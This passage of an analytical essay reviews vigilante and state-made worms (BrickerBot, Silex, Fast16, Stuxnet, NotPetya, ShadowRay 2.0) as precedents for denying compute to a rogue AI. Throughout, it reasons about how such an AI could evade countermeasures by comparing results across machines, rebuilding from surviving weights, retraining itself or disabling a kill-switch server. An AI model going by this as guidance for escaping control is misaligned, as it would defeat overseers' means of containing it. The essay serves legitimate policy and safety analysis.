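Silex also seems to have come from a central machine. Cashdollar (2019), in *SIRT Advisory*, traced the attack on his decoy to a rented server in Iran. The published analyses do not describe any disabled device attacking another, and a device that no longer works could hardly do so.

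A program that disables a machine at once cannot use it to spread to others, so its reach depends on the machines its author already controls. BrickerBot and Silex are therefore poor evidence of how far a destructive worm would spread, but better evidence of what destruction does to devices, owners and botnets.

### The claim of ten million devices

Radware's decoys recorded 1,895 attempts to disable them between 20 and 25 March 2017. Some accounts place this attack in April, probably because Radware's later alert, *BrickerBot* (2017), says the company identified the botnet in early April. A slower series of attacks began in the same hour as the first and was still going on in April. It came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

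BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy". According to the security company F5, it supposedly began in November 2016 and was meant to clear the internet of vulnerable devices that criminals could easily take over. Janit0r described destruction as a last resort. Slashdot, a technology news site, relays the claim that BrickerBot had 84 routines for securing devices and a "Plan B" for those too badly designed to protect.

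BrickerBot's author, Janit0r, claimed that it had bricked two million IoT devices as of April 2017 (Help Net Security, *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, 2017). When announcing retirement on 10 December 2017, Janit0r claimed more than ten million.

The small number of attacking devices does not rule out the figure of ten million, which over about 400 days is 25,000 a day, or roughly 110 for each of the 223 devices that Radware found. A better reason to doubt it is that successful attacks did not always destroy the device. LevelBlue's *BrickerBot mod_plaintext Analysis*, an examination of code that Janit0r released on retiring, finds that the program could not permanently disable many of its targets. It restarted them, shut them down, changed their settings or returned them to factory defaults. Once an owner had the device working again, BrickerBot probably attacked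 it again, so the ten million may include many repeat hits. LevelBlue's analyst found Janit0r's manifesto on a few thousand devices and signs of break-ins on quite a lot of others, but far fewer than ten million in all.

Some of the damage was certainly real. A colleague of one of Radware's researchers volunteered a security camera for a test of BrickerBot's commands. The camera dropped off the network, and neither a restart nor a factory reset fixed it.

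Allison Nixon of the intelligence company Flashpoint was more sceptical about the program's reach, telling Krebs (2018) that there was no evidence of mass attacks by BrickerBot and that people who ran decoys had never seen it. Her claims were too strong, because Radware's decoys had recorded thousands of attempts. Decoys could easily miss BrickerBot, however, since the waiting devices responded only to devices that probed them. The released code also searched for victims, but LevelBlue notes that its author had tried to make it avoid decoys.

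A later attack shows what traces mass destruction can leave. In October 2023 somebody disabled about 600,000 routers belonging to customers of the American internet provider Windstream. According to CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024), customers in 18 states filled online forums with complaints. Janit0r claimed to have disabled more than sixteen times as many devices. Those would have been spread over a year and many countries, and few people would report a dead camera to anyone but the shop. Even so, a total in the millions should have left clearer traces than outsiders found. Janit0r did publish a list of outages at internet providers, but the list cannot establish what caused them.

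### The Sierra Tel outage

One of those outages struck Sierra Tel, a telephone and internet provider in the Californian towns of Oakhurst and Mariposa. On 10 April 2017 many customers lost internet access. Sierra News Online's *Internet Issues For Some Sierra Tel Customers* reports that the outage had lasted more than 30 hours by the next day, and that estimates of the number affected ranged from hundreds to thousands. Some customers also lost telephone service, according to Tripwire.

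The fault was in one model of Zyxel modem. Customers queued at Sierra Tel's offices to exchange theirs, and the company soon ran out of its 1,500 spares. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* reports that when Sierra Tel tried to order 2,000 more, Zyxel could offer only 100, some time the following week. After the spares ran out, customers had to leave their modems with technicians, who blocked the vulnerability, installed fresh software and returned them. By Thursday evening the technicians had caught up with the modems they had received, but Tripwire says it took almost two weeks before the company could announce that repairs were nearly finished.

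The repairs show the limits of bricking as a way to deny compute. The modems themselves were undamaged, and the slow part was getting thousands of them from people's homes to a technician. Bricking scattered home devices might therefore keep a rogue AI from using them for days or weeks. Wiping a server in a data centre might gain very little time, because technicians are on site and operators can often reinstall its software remotely.

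Janit0r alerted a journalist to the outage and admitted that BrickerBot had been active on Sierra Tel's network. But Janit0r said, in a statement that Radware quotes, that the modems "had also just been mass-infected with malware", and suggested that the malware was Mirai.

Blame is hard to assign because BrickerBot targeted devices that other malware had infected, so both programs would often be on the same modems, and either could have disabled them. In November 2016 criminals added an attack on certain Zyxel and Speedport routers to a Mirai botnet, as KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reports, and customers of Deutsche Telekom and other European providers lost their connections. Janit0r later claimed a part in that outage too, saying BrickerBot had deliberately cut routers off so that Mirai could not infect them.

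Sierra Tel's spokeswoman, Laura Norman, said the attackers had returned the modems to their factory settings, so they could no longer identify themselves to the network. This fits BrickerBot, since LevelBlue found that the released code reset some devices it could not destroy. But Janit0r released that code eight months later, and other malware might have had the same effect. Installing fresh software would also have erased most of the evidence on the modems. BrickerBot probably played some part, though the evidence for this is largely its author's word, and nobody has shown how many modems it disabled.

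A government that released a destructive program against a rogue AI could face the same confusion. If a telephone network failed, officials would need to know whether the AI or their own program had caused the failure before they could decide whether to stop the program.

### Silex

Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, found Silex on 25 June 2019 on a decoy he kept at home. Silex used factory passwords to log in to devices, then wiped their storage, cut their network connections and shut them down. Its author, who went by the name Light Leafon, said he was a 14-year-old boy in Europe. Trend Micro's *Silex Malware Bricks IoT Devices with Weak Passwords* names two other teenagers as co-creators.

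According to Xpertfeed's *New Silex malware is bricking IoT devices, has scary plans* (2019), a repost of a ZDNet article, the number of devices disabled by Silex rose from about 350 to 2,000 in an hour. Cashdollar told Threatpost that the number peaked at around 4,000, but did not explain how the devices were counted.

The boy gave different accounts of his motive. He told another researcher that Silex had started as a joke and that he planned to add more ways of breaking in. But in a message inside the program, reproduced in Duo's *The Curious Case of Silexbot*, he apologised to owners and said he was "getting sick of" unskilled people building botnets and selling access to them. Cashdollar accepted the second explanation after corresponding with him.

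Silex lasted about a day before its author, nervous about the attention, shut down the server that controlled it. When Cashdollar ran a copy on a spare computer, it tried to contact the server, got no answer and hung. Trend Micro agrees that Silex could not infect new machines without the server, but says it was still running on those it had already infected.

Whether or not the boy intended it, the server worked as a kill switch, and a much faster one than Welchia's expiry date, because Silex depended on that one machine. Anyone else who took the server offline or blocked access to it could presumably have stopped Silex too, and a rogue AI under attack would have a strong reason to try. Switching the server off did not repair the devices Silex had already disabled.

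Because the server was in Iran, some people wrongly speculated that Silex was Iranian retaliation, which alarmed the boy further. Little came of the mistake, but a rival state might react very differently if, during a crisis, it misjudged the origin of a program that was disabling its equipment.

Silex would attack any Unix-like system with a factory password, so it could wipe Linux servers as well as cameras. Ben Seri of the security company Armis said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Silexbot Bricks Nearly 4000 IoT Devices* that outdated connected devices in many industries have critical functions, such as controlling production lines, monitoring patients or supporting life. Seri was warning about future ransomware, and none of the reports mentions Silex hitting a hospital. But a program that selects targets by their passwords has no way to avoid devices with critical functions.

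### Whether attacks from insecure devices declined

No published measurement shows that either program reduced attacks. Silex disabled 4,000 devices, less than 1 per cent of Mirai's reported peak, which is too few to expect a visible effect. BrickerBot's effect is harder to judge because Mirai shrank while BrickerBot was active.

*A Secure Contained Testbed for Analyzing IoT Botnets* (2019) cites two estimates that cannot be used to measure a decline in infections, because the first appears to be a total and the second is a minimum for a single day. McAfee put the number of devices infected by Mirai in late 2016 at about 2.5 million, and Bitdefender reported in September 2017 that researchers could see at least 100,000 devices a day infected by Mirai or similar malware. The study that Herwig and colleagues cite is more consistent and does show a fall between 2016 and 2017. BrickerBot may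 have contributed to this fall, but so may Hajime, rival criminals and the providers' repairs.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from F5, which noticed a lull in attacks by connected devices and suggested in August 2017 that vigilante programs such as BrickerBot or Hajime might be the cause. Janit0r agreed and criticised the company for being so tentative. F5's Justin Shattuck replied that without more data a responsible researcher could only speculate, and he asked to see the project's records.

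If BrickerBot had been holding attacks down, they should have increased after its author retired in December 2017, other things being equal. Testing this would require counts from the same decoys before and after that date. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020) reports 1.8 million attempts to log in to its decoys through Telnet. Of these, 13 per cent carried Mirai's signature, and the number of Mirai attempts was "quite stable". There is no earlier count from these decoys, but infected devices were evidently still searching for new ones.

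Nixon argued that BrickerBot might have made matters worse. Mirai often shut down Telnet after infecting a device, which kept rival malware out. When investigators or rivals took a Mirai control server offline, its devices stayed infected but idle, with Telnet still closed. If BrickerBot only restarted such a device, Telnet came back on and the next attacker could log in. Nobody knows how often this happened. An attack on a rogue AI could go wrong in the same way, because a machine that restarts instead of breaking may become available to the AI again.

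### Pressure on manufacturers, and the bill for owners

Janit0r could also defend the project without showing that it had shrunk any botnet. As Tripwire describes the reasoning, an owner who ignores security warnings will notice a dead router, and the broken device becomes the manufacturer's problem. Enough complaints and returns should then push manufacturers and providers to sell safer equipment.

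Some evidence suggests that this worked on providers. According to Xpertfeed, BrickerBot led some of them to secure their networks against certain attacks, although nobody could fully quantify its impact. Sierra Tel closed the vulnerability in its modems within days of the outage, though it is uncertain which program caused the outage. But a repair forced on a provider may be incomplete. Loeb (2017) cites a newspaper report that after a similar outage at the Indian provider BSNL, the reset modems were still vulnerable, even with new passwords.

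The argument is much weaker for manufacturers. When its Zyxel modems failed, Sierra Tel tried to buy 2,000 more from Zyxel. Cashdollar told Threatpost that the owner of a $30 camera would probably assume it had simply broken and buy another. The manufacturer might then gain a sale, and F5 points out that the new device could be just as insecure as the old one.

The people harmed had only bought a badly made product. They lost their connection, spent hours in a queue or paid for a replacement, usually without learning why. None of the sources gives a total for these losses for BrickerBot or Silex. In the Windstream case, which had no known vigilante motive, CircleID mentions one subscriber who put the cost of the interruption at more than $1,500.

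Janit0r eventually worried that the project was making people complacent. According to SC Magazine, Janit0r still considered it "a technical success", but feared that when dangerous botnets soon faded, the researchers who had warned about them seemed to be crying wolf. If BrickerBot really was removing the botnets, it was also weakening the public pressure that was supposed to make devices safer.

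## Fast16, Stuxnet and NotPetya, state-made worms with a chosen target

The makers of BrickerBot and Silex attacked any device that had a factory password. Governments have also released self-spreading programs, but with far more money and expertise, and against targets they had chosen in advance. If the vigilante worms did poorly because amateurs made them, state-made worms should have done better.

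The nearest known precedent for suppressing a dangerous computation is Fast16, a worm that falsified physics simulations. Its makers compiled the only known version in August 2005, but nobody publicly explained how it worked until April 2026, when the American security company SentinelOne published *fast16*. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified the simulations as models of nuclear weapon explosions.

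### How Fast16 falsified a calculation

Some nuclear weapons use high explosives to squeeze a uranium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Engineers can model this on a computer to check whether a design would compress the core enough. Fast16 interfered with two commercial programs that can do this modeling, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers also use both programs to model things like car crashes.

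Fast16 did not interfere with almost anything these programs do, so an engineer who modelled a car crash on an infected computer would have received correct results. According to Symantec, it acted only in full-scale simulations of an explosion, and only when the simulated density passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion.

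Above that density, Fast16 replaced the calculated pressure with a lower one. The owners kept their computers and all their processing power, but got wrong answers. Corrupting results is a form of compute denial, and its advantage over occupying or disabling a machine is that people who trust a false result have no reason to look for another computer.

The engineers could have exposed the deception by repeating the calculation on a clean computer. SentinelOne thinks this is why Fast16 was a worm. It copied itself to other computers on the same network, and Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who found the worm's code, says in NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* that a second computer would therefore also give "the right wrong answer". Covert sabotage does not generally need self-spreading code, but it can help when the victim might check a result on another computer.

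Fast16 would not normally install itself on a computer if it found any of 18 security products there, presumably because they might have detected it. A protected computer in the same building would have kept giving the right answer, and engineers could have noticed the discrepancy. The worm's makers seem to have accepted that risk to avoid detection by security software. Anyone who tried to corrupt a rogue AI's calculations would face the same choice, and an AI would probably compare results across its machines more systematically than a team of engineers in 2005.

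Fast16 also limited where it spread, copying itself only to computers whose addresses looked internal or close by. Symantec concludes that its makers built it to stay inside the target's network. Weaver and Ellis warned that an infected laptop could still carry a worm with such limits into another organisation. Nobody knows whether this happened with Fast16. If it did, the worm would have done little there unless that organisation was also simulating nuclear weapons.

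### Who made Fast16, and against whom

The first public trace of Fast16 appeared in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool helped NSA operators who had broken into a computer to recognise other hackers' programs on it. Its instructions for some programs were to pull back, but for Fast16 they were "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about the worm and did not want its operators to investigate it, but the instruction does not prove that the agency wrote it.

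SentinelOne also found that the code contained traces of an old system for tracking software revisions, which few Windows programmers used by then. These traces suggest long-serving engineers trained in the secure computing environments of governments and armed forces. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers the worm "probably US in origin". Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, thinks the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it. The NSA and the CIA told NPR they had nothing to offer on the subject, and the Israeli military did not reply.

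The case for Iran as the target rests mainly on the timing and the software. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zetter that the dates, the access required and the focus on uranium all pointed to Iran's weapons programme (*Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*). Academic publications show that Iranians were using both simulation programs at the time. Albright could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

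Guerrero-Saade is also confident that Fast16 attacked Iran, because nobody has heard of comparable sabotage against any other country's programme in those years. Fast16 itself remained unexplained for two decades, which weakens this argument, because similar operations elsewhere could also have escaped notice. Guerrero-Saade accepts that nobody knows everywhere it ran, and mentions that North Korea was having many missile problems at the time. In *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program*, he puts only Stuxnet in the same class of sabotage.

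### Whether Fast16 delayed anything

Albright thinks Fast16 could have been very disruptive, wasting the engineers' time and money and lowering their morale. They might have added explosives or changed their equations to solve a problem that did not exist, then got another bad result. This is an inference from the code and from what is known of Iran's programme. No engineer has described working with the falsified results, and the victims may never have found the worm.

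The false results may also have been less convincing than this suggests. Albright told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found the graphs unusual if the worm lowered the true values by 1 to 5 per cent, but Symantec describes larger changes. In one program, the reported pressure was accurate at a density of 30, then became a steadily smaller share of the true value, falling towards 1 per cent at 60. If the reduction was linear, the figure would already have been about 10 per cent too low at 33, the density Symantec used in a test. Symantec adds that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, since the worm changed one output without adjusting everything that depended on it.

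It is unclear which wrong conclusion the engineers would have drawn. In Zetter's account, the worm made successful tests look like failures. In Symantec's own test, the simulated uranium compressed more than it should have, and the company leaves open whether a working design would have looked like a failure, a failed design would have looked like it worked, or both would only have looked strange. Any of these might have delayed a bomb.

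Indirect evidence, which Symantec calls anecdotal, suggests that the users noticed something. Fast16 could recognise up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers appear to have added at least one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users blamed the software for their odd results and went back to an earlier release, and that the worm's makers learned of this and attacked that release too. If so, Fast16 did disrupt the work, but partly through a visible malfunction, and its makers needed current intelligence to keep it effective.

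It is also unclear how much weapons work there was to delay. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, two years before the known version of Fast16. If they were right, Fast16 may have had very little to sabotage. Israeli and German agencies have long insisted that Iran revived the programme in 2005. Albright believes it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly through computer simulation, which would have made the simulations unusually important.

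Any delay Fast16 caused was temporary. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reports that many recent Iranian studies disregard a ban on modelling nuclear explosive devices, which Iran had accepted in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Two decades after Fast16, Iranian scientists still had the software and skills for such modelling. But Zetter thinks the aim was to slow the programme long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations, and a temporary delay could have achieved that.

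Fast16 is most impressive for its secrecy. Somebody uploaded a copy in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Even in 2026 only one program flagged it, and with limited confidence. But a rogue AI might uncover such code sooner. Guerrero-Saade found the file in 2019 and failed for years to work out what it did. This year a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, worked out most of it in about two weeks and had AI models check his analysis. SentinelOne has since turned the analysis into a test of whether AI models can do all of it without help. A rogue AI would also have a strong reason to search for the cause if its own calculations were going wrong.

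### How Stuxnet chose its machines

Stuxnet is the better-known worm from the same period, and Zetter thinks the two were parts of one campaign. It attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium gas, at Iran's Natanz plant. According to Zetter, its makers registered internet addresses for its control servers in November 2005, tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006 and showed the results to President George W. Bush, who authorised the operation. In the autumn of 2007 a Dutch mole installed the worm on machines in Iran. Journalists and researchers widely hold the United States and Israel responsible, but neither government has formally admitted it.

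No vigilante worm was tested this way, on equipment like its target's. The makers of digital vermin could not run such a test unless they had a copy of the rogue AI and knew how it would respond.

Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges by changing their internal pressure or rotation speed, while operators saw normal readings.

The most detailed study of the 2009 and 2010 versions is *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), which Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien wrote for Symantec. They found that the worm changed motor speeds only where an industrial controller ran a particular arrangement of equipment, including at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The drives also had to be running at speeds that suit centrifuges and few other machines. If a factory used the same brand of controller to fill bottles, Stuxnet could infect its computers but would not change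 how the bottling line ran.

### Stuxnet's limits on spreading

Stuxnet's makers also tried to restrict its spread. Each infected USB stick could pass the worm to only three computers, and the worm would not infect new machines after 24 June 2012. Even so, Falliere and colleagues estimated that it had infected about 100,000 hosts by 29 September 2010, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. They counted machines that tried to contact the worm's control servers, so they would have missed many infected machines without an internet connection.

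Stuxnet's limit of three computers per USB stick did not cap the total number of infections. If every infected computer passes the worm to one stick, and that stick infects three more computers, the number of new infections triples each round. Starting from one computer, the tenth round would add about 59,000 infections and the eleventh about 177,000. Stuxnet could also spread across local networks, where this limit did not apply.

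Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) describes an earlier, more restrained version of the worm, from 2007 or before, that spread only by infecting engineering files for the controllers it was meant to attack. The makers later added more aggressive ways to spread. They have not explained why, but they may have found that the restrained version did not reach the plant often enough. Anyone building a worm to attack a rogue AI would be under the same pressure, because any rule that keeps the worm away from bystanders may also keep it away from some of the AI's machines.

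Zetter writes that people discovered Stuxnet only after it began spreading to systems outside Natanz and crashing them. Calling this an "escape" may be misleading, at least for the later versions. The worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through, which Falliere and colleagues used to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers seem to have released it outside the plant and relied on it to spread inside. If so, they accepted from the start that it would infect other people's computers.

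Stuxnet did those people little harm, considering how many there were. The oil company Chevron told the Wall Street Journal in 2012 that the worm had reached its network and done no damage. Other organisations had to find and remove it, and some of their computers kept crashing. Nobody has reported that it wrecked machinery outside Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet's expiry date, like Welchia's, was too distant to help much, since Stuxnet could still infect new computers for two years after its discovery.

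### The dispute over the centrifuges

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from a 2010 paper by Albright's institute, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond noted that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. They argued that Stuxnet was a plausible cause, because the worm's instructions matched the centrifuges' speed and the timing fitted. But the evidence was circumstantial, and Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage.

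NPR repeats a report that Stuxnet destroyed a fifth of the centrifuges Iran was using, which is compatible with the figure of 1,000. International inspectors counted about 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz in August 2009, but only about 4,600 were enriching uranium. A thousand centrifuges would be 22 per cent of those in use and 12 per cent of those installed.

It is less clear how long this delayed Iran. US officials told David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012 that the whole sabotage effort had set the programme back by 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted it. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy all the centrifuges quickly, but might have succeeded, at least for a time, if it was meant to destroy a limited number and slow the plant's expansion.

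Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), argued that even this was too generous. The inspectors' data showed that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period of the supposed attacks, and Iran learned from the worm's discovery to protect its plants better. Barzashka suggested that Stuxnet might on balance have helped Iran. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) also found only a temporary slowdown, which took money and expertise that few states have.

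Growth in capacity does not show that Stuxnet failed, because Iran was installing new centrifuges at the same time and its capacity might have grown faster without the worm. Estimates of how many Blaster infections Welchia prevented also depend on what would have happened without the worm. But Barzashka's data rule out the strongest claims for Stuxnet. Iran had thousands of centrifuges that were not yet enriching, so it could lose a thousand without a lasting effect on production. The attackers had a mole, a test site and at least two years of preparation, and at best they probably delayed Iran by months or a couple of years.

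A delay like that can be valuable to a government trying to slow a rival's project. Zetter adds that Stuxnet kept doing harm after it was discovered, because Iranian engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. A rogue AI might also have to spend effort checking its machines, but it seems unlikely to lose morale.

### NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine

On 27 June 2017 NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program used by many companies doing business there. It then spread through companies' internal networks, partly with an exploit that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers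 over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

NotPetya did more to deny computing power than any vigilante worm. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (WIRED, 2018) reports that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost all of its computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while the company handled much of its business by hand. Fast, destructive code can evidently disable computers in bulk, including servers in data centres, even at companies like these, which were well funded and had professional security teams.

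Maersk's recovery also shows that the effect can be temporary. NotPetya destroyed data but left the hardware intact, so the machines could be used again once people had reinstalled the software. According to Greenberg, the company could rebuild its network so quickly only because a server in Ghana, offline during a power cut when the worm struck, held the one surviving copy of crucial data. A rogue AI with one intact copy of its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, could also rebuild, provided it had machines to run on and some way to reinstall their software.

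NotPetya also did very large damage outside Ukraine. Within a day, Microsoft found infected machines in 64 other countries. Victims included the drug company Merck, the delivery company FedEx, the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain and the state-controlled Russian oil company Rosneft. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospitals could not use their surgery, radiology and cardiology computers for about a week, according to the US Justice Department.

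The best-known estimate of the total loss from NotPetya is $10 billion. Greenberg took it from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed. Nobody has published how the White House calculated it. Greenberg also lists losses of about $870 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at Saint-Gobain, $300 million at Maersk, $188 million at the food company Mondelez and $129 million at the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These add up to less than $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the $10 billion would have to come from other victims.

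Estimates differ even for the same companies. The Justice Department put the combined losses of Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion, while Greenberg's figures for Merck and FedEx alone add up to $1.27 billion. The $10 billion total, an official estimate, is therefore rough. But the six companies' losses alone make NotPetya far more costly to bystanders than any vigilante worm on record.

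Russian intelligence may not have tried to avoid this. Some analysts think the attackers wanted to frighten foreign companies away from Ukraine, in which case the worm partly did what they intended. The infections in Russia suggest that they lost control of it or did not much care where it went. NotPetya is therefore better evidence of what happens when a government is not careful than of what a careful government could manage.

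### Where the selectivity came from

All three worms had some limit on where they spread. NotPetya's was in one respect tighter than Stuxnet's, because NotPetya entered through a Ukrainian tax program, M.E.Doc, and then spread mainly inside the networks it had reached. Its makers overlooked or ignored the fact that a company's internal network can cross national borders. Greenberg describes how Maersk staff had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, which gave the worm access to offices and ports around the world.

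Stuxnet spread to far more places than its makers needed, but it usually did nothing there because its payload, the part of a worm that does its work after infecting a machine, acted only on a rare arrangement of motors. Fast16's payload acted only on a rare kind of simulation. NotPetya's acted on almost any Windows computer the worm could enter, so whenever containment failed, the worm wrecked more machines.

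A narrow payload is therefore more dependable than a limit on spreading, because it still works after the limit has failed. It would not suit digital vermin as Vermeer describes them, since they would use up the processing power of any machine the AI might occupy. Their payload would be indiscriminate, like NotPetya's, even if it did less damage to each machine. Hunter/killer AI, Vermeer's other tool, is supposed to be selective, so it would need a way to tell the rogue AI from everything else.

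A narrow payload requires detailed knowledge of its target. The makers of Fast16 understood nuclear weapon design as well as programming, and seem to have known which version of the software the engineers were using. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that the expertise and human effort behind Fast16 were "massive". Stuxnet's makers knew which motor drives Natanz had bought. A government could collect such knowledge about one rival project over several years, but not in the days or hours that Vermeer's scenario might allow.

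### Whether AI workloads have so clear a mark

To spare bystanders, a worm aimed at a dangerous AI would need an equivalent of Fast16's density threshold, a feature that the dangerous computation must have and ordinary ones never do. Such a feature probably does not exist. Training or running a large model consists mostly of multiplying arrays of numbers, and a dangerous model does this on the same chips, with much of the same software, as a translation service. A model is dangerous because of what it does, and the arithmetic alone reveals little about that.

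Small errors in recognition would matter because the dangerous machines would probably be a small minority. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 servers are running AI models and a rogue AI occupies 100 of them. A worm that identifies all 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would also disable 999 innocent servers, more than 90 per cent of all those disabled. Fast16 hardly had this problem, because it targeted simulations of uranium implosion, which no car maker runs.

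The most promising mark is probably the model's weights. Copies of a model share the same weights, and if the rogue AI came from a known developer, that developer could compare them with the originals. The mark would fail for a model that anyone can download, such as Qwen, because many innocent people would be running the same weights. A capable AI might also retrain itself or move to a different model, since it could change almost everything about the software it runs on, whereas Iran's engineers could not change the density that uranium reaches in an implosion.

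Size is also a poor way to identify a target. A training run on thousands of chips is hard to hide, but a company building a harmless product may need just as many. A program on a single server would also collect much less information about the site than the inspectors whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to admit.

The outlook is somewhat better if a government already knows which data centre it wants to sabotage. Location then largely determines the target, as it did for Stuxnet at Natanz. Fast16 is a closer precedent for degrading a rival's training run than Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their comparison. The saboteur would still have to get inside and keep up with frequent changes to the software, whereas Fast16 had to follow only about ten versions over several years.

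Falsified results might also be less effective against AI developers than against weapon designers. Iran was not conducting nuclear tests that could have exposed the errors in its simulations. AI developers constantly test their models on questions with known answers, and they save copies during training so they can go back to an earlier one if something goes wrong. Training also tolerates some small errors, so subtle corruption might have no effect, while corruption large enough to matter would probably be noticed.

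Engineers could mistake sabotage for ordinary hardware faults for a while, because such faults are common in large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. A few came from chips that had silently produced wrong results. But engineers also have routines for finding and replacing faulty machines.

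A rogue AI scattered across many networks could check its results even more easily, by running the same calculation on machines in two countries and comparing the answers. Fast16 dealt with this kind of check by infecting neighbouring computers inside one organisation. To fool a scattered AI, a worm would have to corrupt machines almost everywhere, and in the same way, before the AI noticed that the answers differed.

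Corrupting an AI's calculations might not stop it. Engineers who wrongly believe that their bomb design has failed will not build the bomb, so giving them false results works nearly as well as giving them none. But a rogue AI that controls a power station may keep operating it after receiving false results, and nobody could predict what it would do.

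## ShadowRay 2.0 and malware that competes for AI computing power

Vermeer compared digital vermin to self-spreading programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. A mining program, or miner, does huge numbers of repetitive calculations in return for coins, so it earns more if it takes more processing power. Since late 2023, criminals have been putting miners on machines that run AI workloads. These miners compete directly for computing power, which the vigilante worms on cameras and routers hardly did.

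The main case is ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that the security company Oligo discovered in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the campaign spread between groups of computers running a program called Ray.

### Why Ray clusters were exposed

Ray is free software that divides an AI job, such as training a model, across a cluster of computers. Ray has to run whatever code its users send it, so its developers at Anyscale designed it for closed networks where everyone with access is trusted. Many users connected their clusters to the internet anyway, without adding a login.

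Oligo first reported attacks on such clusters in March 2024. Ray's developers fixed some related problems but disputed that this one was a flaw, although the US government's vulnerability database lists it as one. They said Ray was working as designed and told users to secure the network around it. As a result, there was no patch for an administrator or a patching worm to install, and each owner had to change how the cluster was connected.

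### What the operators took

The people behind ShadowRay 2.0 called themselves IronErn440, and Lumelsky and Elbaz think they were unconnected to the earlier attackers. Infected clusters searched the internet for other exposed ones. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the botnet self-propagating, but in their step-by-step account the attackers send the full program to each new victim after a test succeeds, so it is unclear how far ShadowRay 2.0 would have spread if its operators had abandoned it, as Hajime's author apparently did.

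A single break-in could give the operators a whole cluster. The largest one that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The operators particularly wanted clusters with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that rents for $3 to $4 an hour. They rose to first place among more than 100 participants in one mining pool, where miners combine their processing power and share the proceeds.

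Besides mining, the operators copied database passwords and could read their victims' source code, AI models and cloud credentials. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's code, models and data. The operators also used some clusters to attack other websites and servers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that the targets included rival miners' infrastructure.

The operators kept their program on GitLab, a site where developers store and share code, and infected clusters checked there for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the operators had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from this speed that the operators had automated their recovery.

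Silex ended because its author wanted it to and switched off the server it depended on. The ShadowRay 2.0 operators wanted to continue, and removing their code delayed them by five days the first time and two hours the second. Removing the code would not have stopped the miners already running on infected clusters.

### How many clusters were infected

Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet, "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000", compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count comes from the search engine Shodan and includes some honeypots. They call the growth tenfold in a caption, but a tenfold rise to 200,000 would have started from 20,000, not a few thousand. The figures are best read as a rough estimate of how many servers appeared from the internet to be running Ray.

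Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* gives a much lower figure, 5,000, without naming a source. It first describes the machines as infected and later as merely accessible from the internet. It also says a newer version of Ray fixed the flaw, whereas Lumelsky and Elbaz report up-to-date versions were still open to attack. The 5,000 figure may come from an older count, since it is similar to the few thousand servers Oligo saw in 2024. Oligo's larger number is better sourced, but it is a count of exposed servers, only some of which were vulnerable or compromised. Nobody appears to have published a total for infections.

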